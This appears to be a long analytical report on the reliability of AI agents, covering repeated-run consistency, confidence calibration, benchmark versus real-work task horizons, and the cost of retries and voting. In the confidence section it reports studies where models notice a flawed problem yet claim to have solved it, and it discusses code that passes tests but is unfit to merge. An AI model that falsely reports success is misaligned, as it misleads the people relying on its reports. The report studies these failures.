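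Running the same test on new models for a year would also show whether the gap stays fixed. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year and the log-logistic curve is right, ten failures in 1,000 should fall to one or two. If the 50% horizon grows at that rate but the count stays at five or six, the remaining failures have little to do with task length, and people waiting for longer horizons will need another way to reduce them.

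## Do agents repeat their successes and signal their failures?

Two agents with the same average success rate can be worth very different amounts to a firm, because it can plan around failures that follow a pattern. Suppose each gets two-thirds of a firm's expense claims right. One fails on every claim with handwritten receipts, which make up a third of the total, and the other fails a third of the time on every kind of claim. As in the earlier invoice example, a job costs $100 if a person does it and $5 if an AI does, a $20 check catches nine errors in ten, and each missed error costs $2,000. With the first agent, the firm can send the claims with handwritten receipts to a person and stop checking the rest, for an average of $37 a claim. With the second, it has to check every claim and pays an average of $122, more than the $100 it would pay without AI.

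The saving depends on recognizing the difficult claims in advance. If the firm can't tell which claims are difficult, it has to check the first agent's work too. Random failures have one advantage, because running the job again may expose them.

### Counting repeated successes

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate is

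pass^k = (ways to choose k runs from the c successes) / (ways to choose k runs from all n)

Suppose an agent succeeds in five runs out of six. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six runs, and five of them avoid the failure, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%, although the agent's success rate is 83%. Averaging over all the tasks gives the agent's score. For the two agents that handle expense claims, the scores soon diverge:

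| | Always fails on the same third | Fails a third of the time on everything |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 67% | 67% |
| All of four attempts | 67% | 20% |
| All of eight attempts | 67% | 4% |

Yao and colleagues tested customer-service agents, using a language model to play the customer. They graded each attempt by comparing the company's database afterwards with the correct final state. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed fewer than half of the tasks. On the retail tasks, its pass^8, the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25%.

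Real agents combine both patterns. GPT-5 completed about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours in every run and failed another third in every run. But METR runs each task only six times, too few to show that an agent would always succeed or always fail. An agent with a 90% chance of success passes all six runs 53% of the time, and six successes in six runs show with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is above about 61%.

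### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of research questions that require web browsing and files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They dropped the other 24 because those tasks contained errors. They drew on fields such as aviation and nuclear safety to divide reliability into four dimensions, which they measured with twelve metrics. The scores below come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where 1 is perfect.

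| Dimension | What the researchers did | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared results, steps and resources used | 0.69–0.84 |
| Robustness | Rephrased instructions, changed data formats and injected faults into 20% of tool calls | 0.84–0.99 |
| Predictability | Asked the agent afterwards how confident it was, from 0 to 100 | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Had an AI judge look for broken rules and rate the harm | 0.77–1.00 |

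The overall score averages the first three. Safety stays separate so that a good average can't hide a rare disaster.

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy climbed steadily over two years of releases while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Agents handled broken tools well but rephrased instructions less well. On τ-bench, the newest models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

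Between the least and most accurate agents, the success rate rises from 17% to 80% but overall reliability rises only from 0.69 to 0.85, partly because of how the index is built. The least accurate agent already scored 0.92 for robustness, because that measure compares an agent with its own normal performance, and an agent that usually fails can't get much worse. The index also gives only a ninth of its weight to whether an agent gets the same result each time, the same share it gives to whether the agent uses similar amounts of computing.

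That one component looks more encouraging. The four most accurate agents also score highest for consistency of outcomes, from 0.81 to 0.87. An agent would score 0.87 if its five runs agreed on 80% of tasks and split four to one on the rest. The least accurate agent comes fifth, at 0.80, because it fails so consistently.

It also matters which version of the study people cite, because the figures changed. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first draft, gives a range of 30% to 75% for consistency of outcomes. The formula behind those figures scored a task as zero unless every run had the same outcome. With the corrected formula and a slightly different set of models, the range is 55% to 87%. The researchers also found that agents could get some of GAIA's answers from a stray file or from websites that had copied the test, and they blocked these routes for the final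 version.

In the same post, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that reliability may be improving slowly only in comparison with accuracy. If its trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% within three years. They reject that projection because they expect each additional nine to be about as hard to gain as the last. The simplest horizon extrapolation implies the same, at about 13 months per nine, so on this point they differ from the optimists mainly about pace. They also accept that unpredictable failures may stop mattering once failures are rare enough. For high-stakes work without supervision, they put that point at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it.

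A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, praised the study but objected to the equal weights, since a bank cares more about a wrong payment than about uneven computing costs. The reviewer also asked whether the twelve measures overlap, and pointed out that two general-purpose benchmarks can't represent medicine or law. The safety scores also depend on the AI judge, GPT-4o, which is two years older than the newest models it assessed.

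### Results from newer models

Some of the same researchers have since applied these measures to a test that agents had nearly mastered, in which they reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran five agents, based on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five more times each. The most accurate agent also had the most consistent results and used the most consistent amount of computing. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites another study that found the same link between accuracy and consistency on repeated tasks. But the paper itself found that an agent can be consistent on each task without following a coherent strategy across tasks, so an agent that handles one supplier's invoices without error may still make mistakes on another's.

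The latest models are still very inconsistent on tasks near the limit of their ability. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 software changes written by engineers at Toptal, a freelancing company, and chosen because they were hard for leading models. Each model tried each task five times.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs fully right | 23% | 27% |
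| Tasks fully right in all five runs | 15 | 9 |
| Tasks fully right in some runs | 21 | 38 |
| Tasks fully right in no run | 64 | 53 |

The averages are close, but Astra's five runs agreed on 79 tasks and Opus's on only 62. A firm that has to accept the first attempt would prefer Astra, while one with a cheap and trustworthy test could rerun Opus until an attempt passed. Because the benchmark is so hard, most of the agreement was on tasks that the models never got fully right. A firm's ordinary work contains more tasks that are easy for the model, and it can succeed at those every time. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), Astra solved all 25 problems in one set in each of three runs. The related model GPT-6 Sol solved 24 at least once but only 16 in all three runs.

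Models sometimes fail on very easy questions too. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote four versions of each question, asked each version four times, and measured how often a model got all 16 answers right. The best five models were right 96–98% of the time on a single attempt, but got all 16 answers right for only 85.8% of questions on average.

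That is a large drop, but if errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The failures cluster on particular questions, and 73% of the wrong answers across all the models tested involved visual perception. A firm could therefore avoid many of them by not giving the model pictures. Kelly and colleagues used only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and people working without tools got about 91% of the original versions right. These are single questions rather than agent tasks, where misreading a picture might make all the later steps wrong.

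### Errors that breed errors

Small differences between runs can grow on long tasks. In the running-sum experiment described earlier, Sinha and colleagues gave each model the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so that it only had to carry out the steps. Mistakes still led to more mistakes, even in larger models, and the length of the record alone didn't explain the extra errors. If agents behave similarly, a run that goes wrong early will tend to get worse while another run of the same task stays on course, so the result is hard to predict from the task alone.

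Reasoning models were the exception, perhaps because they work out each step afresh instead of continuing the pattern in the record. But reasoning doesn't stop an agent from building on a mistake it hasn't noticed. If it picks the wrong exchange rate in the first hour, every later total that uses that rate will be wrong, even if the arithmetic is perfect. Zhao's finding that two reasoning models did worse when asked for more steps suggests that length causes other trouble too. The sums are good evidence that reasoning removes one cause of compounding errors, but much weaker evidence of how reliable an agent would be on a week-long software project.

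### Do agents know when they have failed?

An agent that fails unpredictably would still be useful if it reported its failures. Suppose an agent gets 80% of the $100 jobs right. If the firm checks every job, the average cost is $83. If the agent flagged every failure and nothing else, the firm could stop checking and give the flagged jobs to a person, and the average cost would be $25. If the agent flagged 90% of its failures and mistakenly flagged 10% of its successes, the average would be $71. If it flagged the same number of jobs at random, the average would be $327.

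An agent's confidence can help a firm decide which jobs to check only if the agent tends to be more confident about its successes than its failures. This is called discrimination, and it is measured as the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Confidence assigned at random would score 0.5. Good calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination. An agent that gets 80% of jobs right and says "80%" about every one is perfectly calibrated, but it is equally confident about its successes and its failures.

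Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's, though agents remained severely overconfident on the airline tasks. Discrimination had improved on those tasks but not on GAIA. Discrimination scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 across the two benchmarks, and the most accurate agent had the lowest.

The predictability scores in the table make this look better than it is. They are Brier scores, calculated here as 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so an agent that always claimed to be certain would score exactly its success rate. The three most accurate agents succeeded 79–80% of the time and scored 0.80 or 0.81. They would have scored higher, about 0.83 or 0.84, by stating 80% confidence every time.

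By contrast, Nadgir and colleagues found that their agents were underconfident, succeeding in 93% of runs but reporting an average confidence of 32%. Confidence fell when tools returned more error messages, but the number of error messages was unrelated to whether the agent eventually succeeded. No agent's confidence separated successes from failures better than chance.

These results depend on asking the agent for a number after the task. The PREreview reviewer considered this method unreliable because the wording of the question can change the answer. Rabanser and colleagues chose it because most users of commercial models can't see the model's internals. Agents may have more usable information about their failures than this number conveys. In the SimpleQA test described earlier, asking models to compare two of their answers removed between a third and two-thirds of their wrong answers.

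A more direct test is to give a model a problem that has no solution. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* paired each of 30 engineering problems with a flawed version and didn't warn the models. It found that a model can notice the flaw and still report that it has solved the problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rejected seven of the 30 flawed problems in one run and nine in another, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected 28 and 27. This big improvement suggests that false reports of success may be easier to fix than poor confidence scores. But when the researchers repeated the test about a day later, Claude Opus 5's score fell by more than its earlier runs had varied. They couldn't tell whether the model's scores vary that much or Anthropic had changed what it was serving.

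Failure is also unusually easy to recognize when a problem is impossible. But an agent that has booked the wrong flight may have no evidence of the mistake, in which case a willingness to admit failure won't help.

### What a forecaster should infer

Time horizons set at a high success rate can make partial automation look further off than it is. On the log-logistic curve, GPT-5's 99% horizon was about 40 seconds, yet the model succeeded in every run on a third of the roughly two-hour tasks. Some of those perfect records may have been luck, but a user who could identify the dependable tasks could have delegated work far longer than 40 seconds. Automation should therefore come earlier in jobs where a firm repeats the same few kinds of task thousands of times and can learn which ones the agent gets right, and later in jobs where each case is new.

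The Princeton trend is only modest evidence that unreliability will last, since the most accurate agents were also the most consistent in their results. The discrimination scores are stronger evidence, because the best was 0.75 and much more accurate agents sometimes did no better than chance. For agents to work unsupervised by 2028, either their failures must become so rare that nobody has to find them, or agents must get much better at pointing them out. The second could happen sooner, because developers have only recently had measurements to aim at. An agent that scored above 0.9 for discrimination on unfamiliar work would be a good reason to shorten the forecast, even if its average success rate hadn't changed.

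## Do benchmark task lengths carry over to real work?

Benchmark task lengths greatly overstate what agents can do at work. The best public models complete 27-hour benchmark tasks about half the time, but agents at OpenAI complete only about half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that the company's researchers give them. Success on real tasks is rising quickly, but seems to depend more on the kind of task than on its length.

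Some of this difference comes from how benchmarks are designed. Benchmark tasks need clear instructions and results that a program can grade, so designers leave out most jobs where the client changes their mind halfway through or nobody can say exactly what counts as finished.

### What agents do for OpenAI's researchers

In November OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents completed research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

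| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of work affected agents' success much more than its length did. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but only 25% of requests to write the code that runs finished models for users. A researcher deciding what to delegate would therefore learn more from a task's type than from its length.

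OpenAI described its method in an earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026). An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcomes were unknown or uncertain. OpenAI has since updated the method, so the figures in the two reports aren't directly comparable.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could skew the measured success rate substantially. If a fifth of the two-to-four-hour tasks had uncertain outcomes and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. An AI classifier can also miss the same errors as the agent it is grading, which would make the measured rate too high.

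The researchers chose which tasks to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the improvement since March could reflect better choices of task as well as better models. At the rates above, for example, a team that split its requests evenly between monitoring and serving code would see 52% succeed. If three-quarters were for monitoring, 66% would succeed, with no change in the agents.

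The bias can also go the other way, because people who trust agents more may give them harder work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues looked at individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. If researchers at OpenAI also began giving agents harder tasks within each band of task lengths, the table understates how much the agents improved.

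The table also leaves out tasks that agents finished with help. In its September report, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. If that was still true in October, agents completed more than 70% of these tasks, but only 35% without help. The time saved depends heavily on how long people spent on each intervention, which might have been a minute or an hour.

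Researchers find agents useful despite the failures. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents, though interviewees complained about poor research judgment and "AI slop". These users are unusually well placed to benefit because they know the work well enough to spot bad results and often have the tools to test the agents' output.

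OpenAI's engineers have also used agents to find out why ChatGPT slows down. Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026) covers more than 1,700 investigations in just over three months. The agents found the root cause in over 600 and proposed a fix in around 400. Engineers released about 15 of those fixes exactly as the agents wrote them.

That is about 4% of the proposed fixes, but the other 96% weren't necessarily wrong. Agents' suggestions influenced or matched about 50 of the fixes that engineers eventually released, and engineers may have preferred their own versions of other proposed fixes. A correct diagnosis saves time even if a person writes the fix. Unreliability slows automation here mainly at the last step, where a mistake could affect everyone who uses ChatGPT.

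### Naam's twelve-minute horizon

Naam uses company data to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. The central estimates are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and about nine for Google. Naam took Google's data from the documents for Gemini 4 Argon. Google concluded in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) that AI was automating some parts of the company's AI research, but that people remained involved and research as a whole had not sped up significantly.

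Naam compares these estimates with the 26.7-hour benchmark horizon, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The horizon implied by the original *AI 2027* scenario is also more than 100 times as long as either company's figure. Naam argues that forecasters who use benchmark trends to predict superintelligence have badly misjudged both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

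OpenAI's figures in the table suggest that the 12-minute estimate is about the right size. The bands' logarithmic midpoints are about 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. With these midpoints, METR's logistic formula gives the horizons in the first two rows below.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
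| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 80% horizon if a fifth of tasks were impossible | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 2.3 times |

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, benchmark horizons would have grown by a factor of 3.9 over the same seven months. The 50% horizon on real tasks grew more slowly than that, and the 80% horizon barely changed. Naam reports the same pattern from June to October.

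The 80% figures are fragile, though, because they extrapolate from tasks of more than two hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the formula would have put their 80% horizon at 24 minutes instead of 16. Doing worse on long tasks makes the curve steeper, which raises the estimated success rate on short ones.

The 50% horizon needs much less extrapolation, so it gives a more trustworthy measure of the gap than Naam's ratio of 133. The gap is still very large, since METR's longest 50% horizon, 27 hours, is about 12 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes.

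### Objections to the comparison

One of the three objections Naam addresses in an addendum concerns the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was used to derive the 26.7 hours. Converting index scores into hours adds error, and the figure also describes the frontier of AI in general. When Naam uses estimates matched to each company's models, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. These imply a benchmark horizon of between six and seven hours, close to the five and a half hours implied by METR's latest results if the usual ratio holds. Using the matched estimates removes about three-quarters of Naam's headline gap, but the remaining gap is still large, and the twelvefold gap at 50% doesn't depend on the index.

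Another objection is that Anthropic, which has published less about how its agents do on real tasks, may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, which is an easier standard than finishing alone. Claude also helped rate the tasks.

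METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's research has accelerated. It draws on confidential information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. As described earlier, METR estimated that progress there had roughly doubled in speed. That estimate covers only clearly defined tasks, and the true speed-up could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.8 times. The speed-up also doesn't show how often Claude finishes a real task.

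Anthropic being ahead also can't explain why OpenAI's models do so much better on benchmarks than on work inside OpenAI. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) names GPT-6 Astra among the models that METR found could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. To have closed a twelvefold gap by being ahead, Anthropic would need a lead of about 13 months at METR's doubling time. Such a lead is possible in principle, but nothing published so far suggests it.

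The third objection, that some real tasks are impossible, is the strongest. METR selects tasks that it believes can be done, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that a skilled person would also fail to do, such as making a wrong idea work or finding a deleted file.

The last row of the table assumes that nobody could have done a fifth of the tasks. In that case, agents succeeded at 57.5% of the possible two-to-four-hour tasks in October and 44% of the possible longer ones. The 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 44, and the gap with METR's implied 80% horizon would shrink from about twentyfold to about sevenfold. The trend would also change, because impossible tasks hold down the overall success rate more as agents get better at the rest. The 80% horizon would have more than doubled in seven months.

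Nobody has published the share of tasks that are impossible. It can be at most 21% for monitoring training runs, since agents succeeded at 79% of those tasks, but it could be higher for more speculative work. An impossible request still wastes a firm's money if the agent falsely reports success, but it does little harm if the agent promptly explains why it can't be done.

People's familiarity with the work also affects the comparison. METR mostly times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. If a newcomer needs five times as long as an insider, a 27-hour METR task would take the insider about five and a half hours, and the twelvefold gap would shrink to 2.4-fold. OpenAI's time estimates could be for either newcomers or insiders. Familiarity could explain more of the gap than any of the three objections, but if it does, METR's hours overstate how much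 work an agent saves an established employee.

A 12-minute horizon may also understate what agents can do. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of two to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. If the same is true of real tasks, a small improvement in AI could raise the 80% horizon from a few minutes to half an hour, and a small measurement error could change the estimate by as much.

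Together, these objections make a 100-fold gap very unlikely. The gap could plausibly be between twofold and tenfold, but the objections give little reason to think it has disappeared.

### Work that a program can't mark

In its November update, METR tried to measure some of what its usual tasks leave out by including tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

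These results fit the earlier argument that AI learns more slowly where nobody can quickly tell whether an attempt succeeded. Still, two tasks about AI research and philosophy can't represent all work that requires judgment. METR's staff also set a high standard for a useful evaluation, one that many human attempts would fail to meet. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. The results are good evidence that benchmark horizons don't yet apply to such work, but little evidence of how long that will last.

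Code that passes automated tests isn't always good enough to use. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to use. Typical problems were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each passing solution, compared with 1.3 hours to do the original task.

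That would save 52 minutes on each task where the agent's code passed. The average saving across all tasks, including the failures, is about 20 minutes. A developer who spent more than 20 minutes per task giving instructions and reading the results would have finished sooner without the agent.

METR followed this up in 2026 with a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real software problems, and a PR (pull request) is a proposed change to a project's code. METR asked four people who maintain such projects to review 296 AI-written changes without running the benchmark's tests. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed those tests. The summary *ai time horizons double every seven months metr study shows* (2026) attributes the rejections to poor code quality and failure to follow the projects' conventions.

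Maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had previously accepted, and METR allowed for this in its estimate. The agents didn't get comments and a chance to revise, as a human programmer normally would. Many of their rejected changes may have needed only one round of feedback to be accepted. Those would take much less work to fix than a total failure, but somebody would still have to give the feedback.

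Mathematics is easier to check than almost anything else, but checking it still takes work. On October 6, OpenAI released a collection of AI-written mathematical results, including formal versions of many proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. Such quick correction is welcome, but it would have been much harder for business plans.

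### Paid work outside AI companies

Two benchmarks use work that people are normally paid to do, and their results look very different. One is GDPval, the OpenAI test described earlier, whose 1,320 tasks include writing a legal brief and preparing a nursing care plan. Professionals compare the deliverables without knowing which are AI-made. By April 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied about 85% of comparisons, up from about 39% for GPT-5.

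If reviewing a deliverable still takes 109 minutes and a person redoes the 15% of deliverables that lose, GPT-5.5 speeds up the work by about 2.4 times, compared with 1.12 times for GPT-5. A flawless model would reach the earlier ceiling of 3.6 times, so most of the possible speedup has already happened. From here on, faster checking would save more time than better drafts.

GDPval makes tasks easier for a model by providing complete instructions and the necessary files, so the model doesn't have to ask a client what they meant. A model can also win a comparison despite a serious mistake, because an expert can prefer its report to one that has no such mistake but is worse overall.

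The other benchmark is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025. It has 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, including animations, product designs, architectural plans and games. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

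The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 3.75%. Poor quality was the most common reason for failure, followed by incomplete work, such as a video that lasted a few seconds instead of eight minutes. Some agents delivered files that wouldn't open.

Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on METR's tasks, so METR's curve would predict success on about a third of projects of the median length. The actual rate was nearly ten times lower, which would match a horizon of about 16 minutes. Much of the gap probably comes from the type of work. An agent can check code by running it, but the agents of 2025 were poor at watching an animation or judging whether a room looked right. Those models are now about a year old, so their scores are better evidence of how unevenly skills carry over than of what agents can do today.

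In the widest study of ordinary jobs, MIT's *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens and colleagues took more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US government's descriptions of occupations. In more than 17,000 evaluations, people who do those jobs judged whether an AI's work was good enough to use. For tasks that take a person three to four hours, the researchers estimated that the AI success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025.

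Mertens and colleagues distinguish two ways automation could arrive. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from failing at a set of tasks to mastering them, then does the same with longer tasks. In a rising tide, AI gradually gets better at nearly all tasks at once. They found mostly a rising tide, with success rates falling only gradually as tasks got longer.

This weakens some conclusions people draw from time horizons. If short tasks fail nearly as often as long ones, dividing a project into small pieces does less to make it reliable. In OpenAI's October figures, an agent has a 35% chance of finishing a four-to-eight-hour task alone. If it has a 46% chance of finishing each of two shorter tasks, it will finish both only 21% of the time, assuming the failures are independent. Cotra's plan for large projects, which already depends on checking, would then depend on it even more.

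Gradual AI improvement across many tasks could still lead to sudden changes in how people work. If AI gets better at all of an accountant's tasks together, many of them could become worth delegating within a year or so of one another.

### Is the gap closing?

Agents are getting better at real work, but benchmark horizons are growing faster. Between March and October, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months on OpenAI's tasks, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's. If both trends are right, the gap between the two horizons grew from about eightfold to about twelvefold. Maintainers' acceptance of AI-written code also seems to have risen more slowly than test scores, though METR had little data on the trend.

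For a forecast, the length of the delay matters more than the size of the gap. At OpenAI's pace of improvement, a twelvefold gap takes about 18 months to close, so in the spring of 2028 agents would do as well on 27-hour research tasks as they now do on METR's tasks of that length. That delay matters to anyone expecting full automation in 2027, but it is short for most firms and workers.

Reaching high success rates takes longer. The table below assumes that the odds of success keep growing at the pace measured so far.

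| Tasks | Growth in the odds of success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2–4 hours, without intervention | 2.9 times in 7 months | around August 2027 | mid-2029 |
| MIT, 3–4 hours, text only | 1.9 times in 15 months | early 2027 | around August 2033 |

The two rows nearly match at 80% but differ by four years at 99%. OpenAI's figures are more recent and may reflect faster progress in 2026, while MIT's cover far more occupations. Mertens and colleagues themselves expect average success rates of 80–95% on most text-based tasks by 2029, with near-perfect results several years later. If some real tasks are impossible, agents will never reach 99% on all of them, and it becomes more useful to ask whether they recognize the ones they can't do.

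Companies could settle much of this with records they already have. OpenAI could draw a random sample of requests from October 2026 and run each new model on that same sample. That would distinguish improvements in the agents from improvements in how people delegate. OpenAI could also pay skilled people who know the code to attempt a few hundred of the requests, which would show how many are impossible and how long the rest take. If the sample included requests that take five to 30 minutes, analysts could measure the 80% horizon instead of extrapolating it. Outside experts could check a share of the AI classifier's classifications.

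Naam calls on Anthropic in particular to publish more, because its claims about acceleration are among the strongest and its evidence is the hardest to see. If agents at Anthropic already finish 80% of ordinary four-hour tasks alone, the company could show this with a table as short as OpenAI's.

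## What does each further nine cost?

A further nine of reliability costs almost nothing when a firm has a cheap, trustworthy test for whether results are right. Without such a test, it can cost more than the work is worth, and for some tasks no amount of money will buy it. A firm can find out which case it is in with the model it already has, by running it again, comparing several runs, giving it more time or paying people to check.

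### Trying again

Suppose an agent gets a job right half the time, its attempts are independent, and a perfect test catches every failure. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.5^n, which is 99.2% for seven attempts and 99.9% for ten.

Raising the limit from seven attempts to ten adds little cost, because the agent stops at its first success and seldom needs the last three. It makes 1.98 attempts on average with a limit of seven and just under two with a limit of ten. At $5 an attempt, raising the success rate from 50% to 99.2% adds about $5 to the cost of each job, and raising it to 99.9% adds another seven cents.

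Real attempts are less independent than this, and retries don't help with tasks that an agent always fails. On the ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 was fully right in 27% of runs. If the runs had been independent, five attempts would have solved about 79% of the tasks at least once, but the actual figure was 47%.

Most tests are imperfect too. Let p be the agent's success rate and q the share of wrong outputs that the checker passes. If the checker passes every right output, then

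share of accepted work that is right = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

If an agent succeeds 50% of the time and its checker passes 5% of wrong outputs, about 95% of the accepted work is right. More attempts don't raise that figure, because each attempt has the same chance of producing a wrong output that the checker passes.

| Agent's success rate | Right, if the checker passes 5% of wrong outputs | If it passes 1% | If it passes 0.1% |
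|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

For each agent in the table, adding a nine to the reliability of accepted work requires adding roughly a nine to the reliability of the checker. Many checkers are nowhere near that reliable. In METR's study of AI-written code, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. Rerunning an agent until its code passes those tests would therefore produce ready-to-use code only about half the time.

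Retrying can also make the accepted work worse. Suppose the 50% agent always succeeds at half of its jobs and always fails at the other half, and a checker passes 5% of wrong outputs. With one attempt per job, 2.5 jobs in 100 end in an undetected error. If the firm allows ten attempts, the checker eventually passes a wrong output for 40% of the jobs the agent can't do. Then 20 jobs in 100 end in an undetected error, and 29% of the accepted work is wrong. A firm that can't tell which jobs the agent will always fail should set a low limit on retries and be suspicious of any job that needed several.

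### Voting

Where no test exists, a firm can run the agent several times and take the most common answer. If the agent is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three runs is right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). A majority of five is right 99.1% of the time and a majority of nine 99.9%, so each further nine takes about four more runs.

That would be a bargain for the earlier job with $50,000 at risk, where a 90% agent and a human check cost $534 on average. Eleven votes at $5 each cost $55 and leave an expected loss of about $15, for a total of $70, compared with $100 for a person.

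But the saving depends on the runs making independent errors. If every run makes the same mistake on one job in 500, those jobs add $100 to the average cost, and the firm is better off paying a person. Adding more votes doesn't remove a shared error, and copies of the same model are likely to share many. Using different models or rewording the instructions should help, but only to the extent that the runs then fail on different jobs.

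Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. Two good legal briefs almost never match word for word, so deciding whether they agree takes another imperfect checker. Voting can also make a weak agent less accurate. If an agent is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, a majority vote over three independent runs is right only 35% of the time.

### A million steps without an error

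Votes are easiest to compare when each one covers a tiny piece of work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) takes this to an extreme with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models could manage five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves, but almost always failed with more.

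Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, and made a separate request for every move. Each request contained only the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the new position. Error rates on moves like these were around one in a thousand, so a single run would have had almost no chance of reaching the end.

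For each move they kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability p and has one wrong rival, requiring a lead of k votes gives

chance that the right answer wins = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p at 99.9%, a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of getting every move right, and a lead of three would give 99.9%. About 50% more computing therefore cuts the chance of failure from 65% to 0.1%, a gain of nearly three nines. A model that got one move in ten wrong would make a hundred times as many mistakes, but it could still finish with a lead of eight, which takes about ten votes a move, or about three times as many.

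The system completed the puzzle without an error. It needed at least three answers for each move, or more than three million answers, and nearly all the cost came from the first three rounds of answers. Choosing a small model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models Meyerson and colleagues considered.

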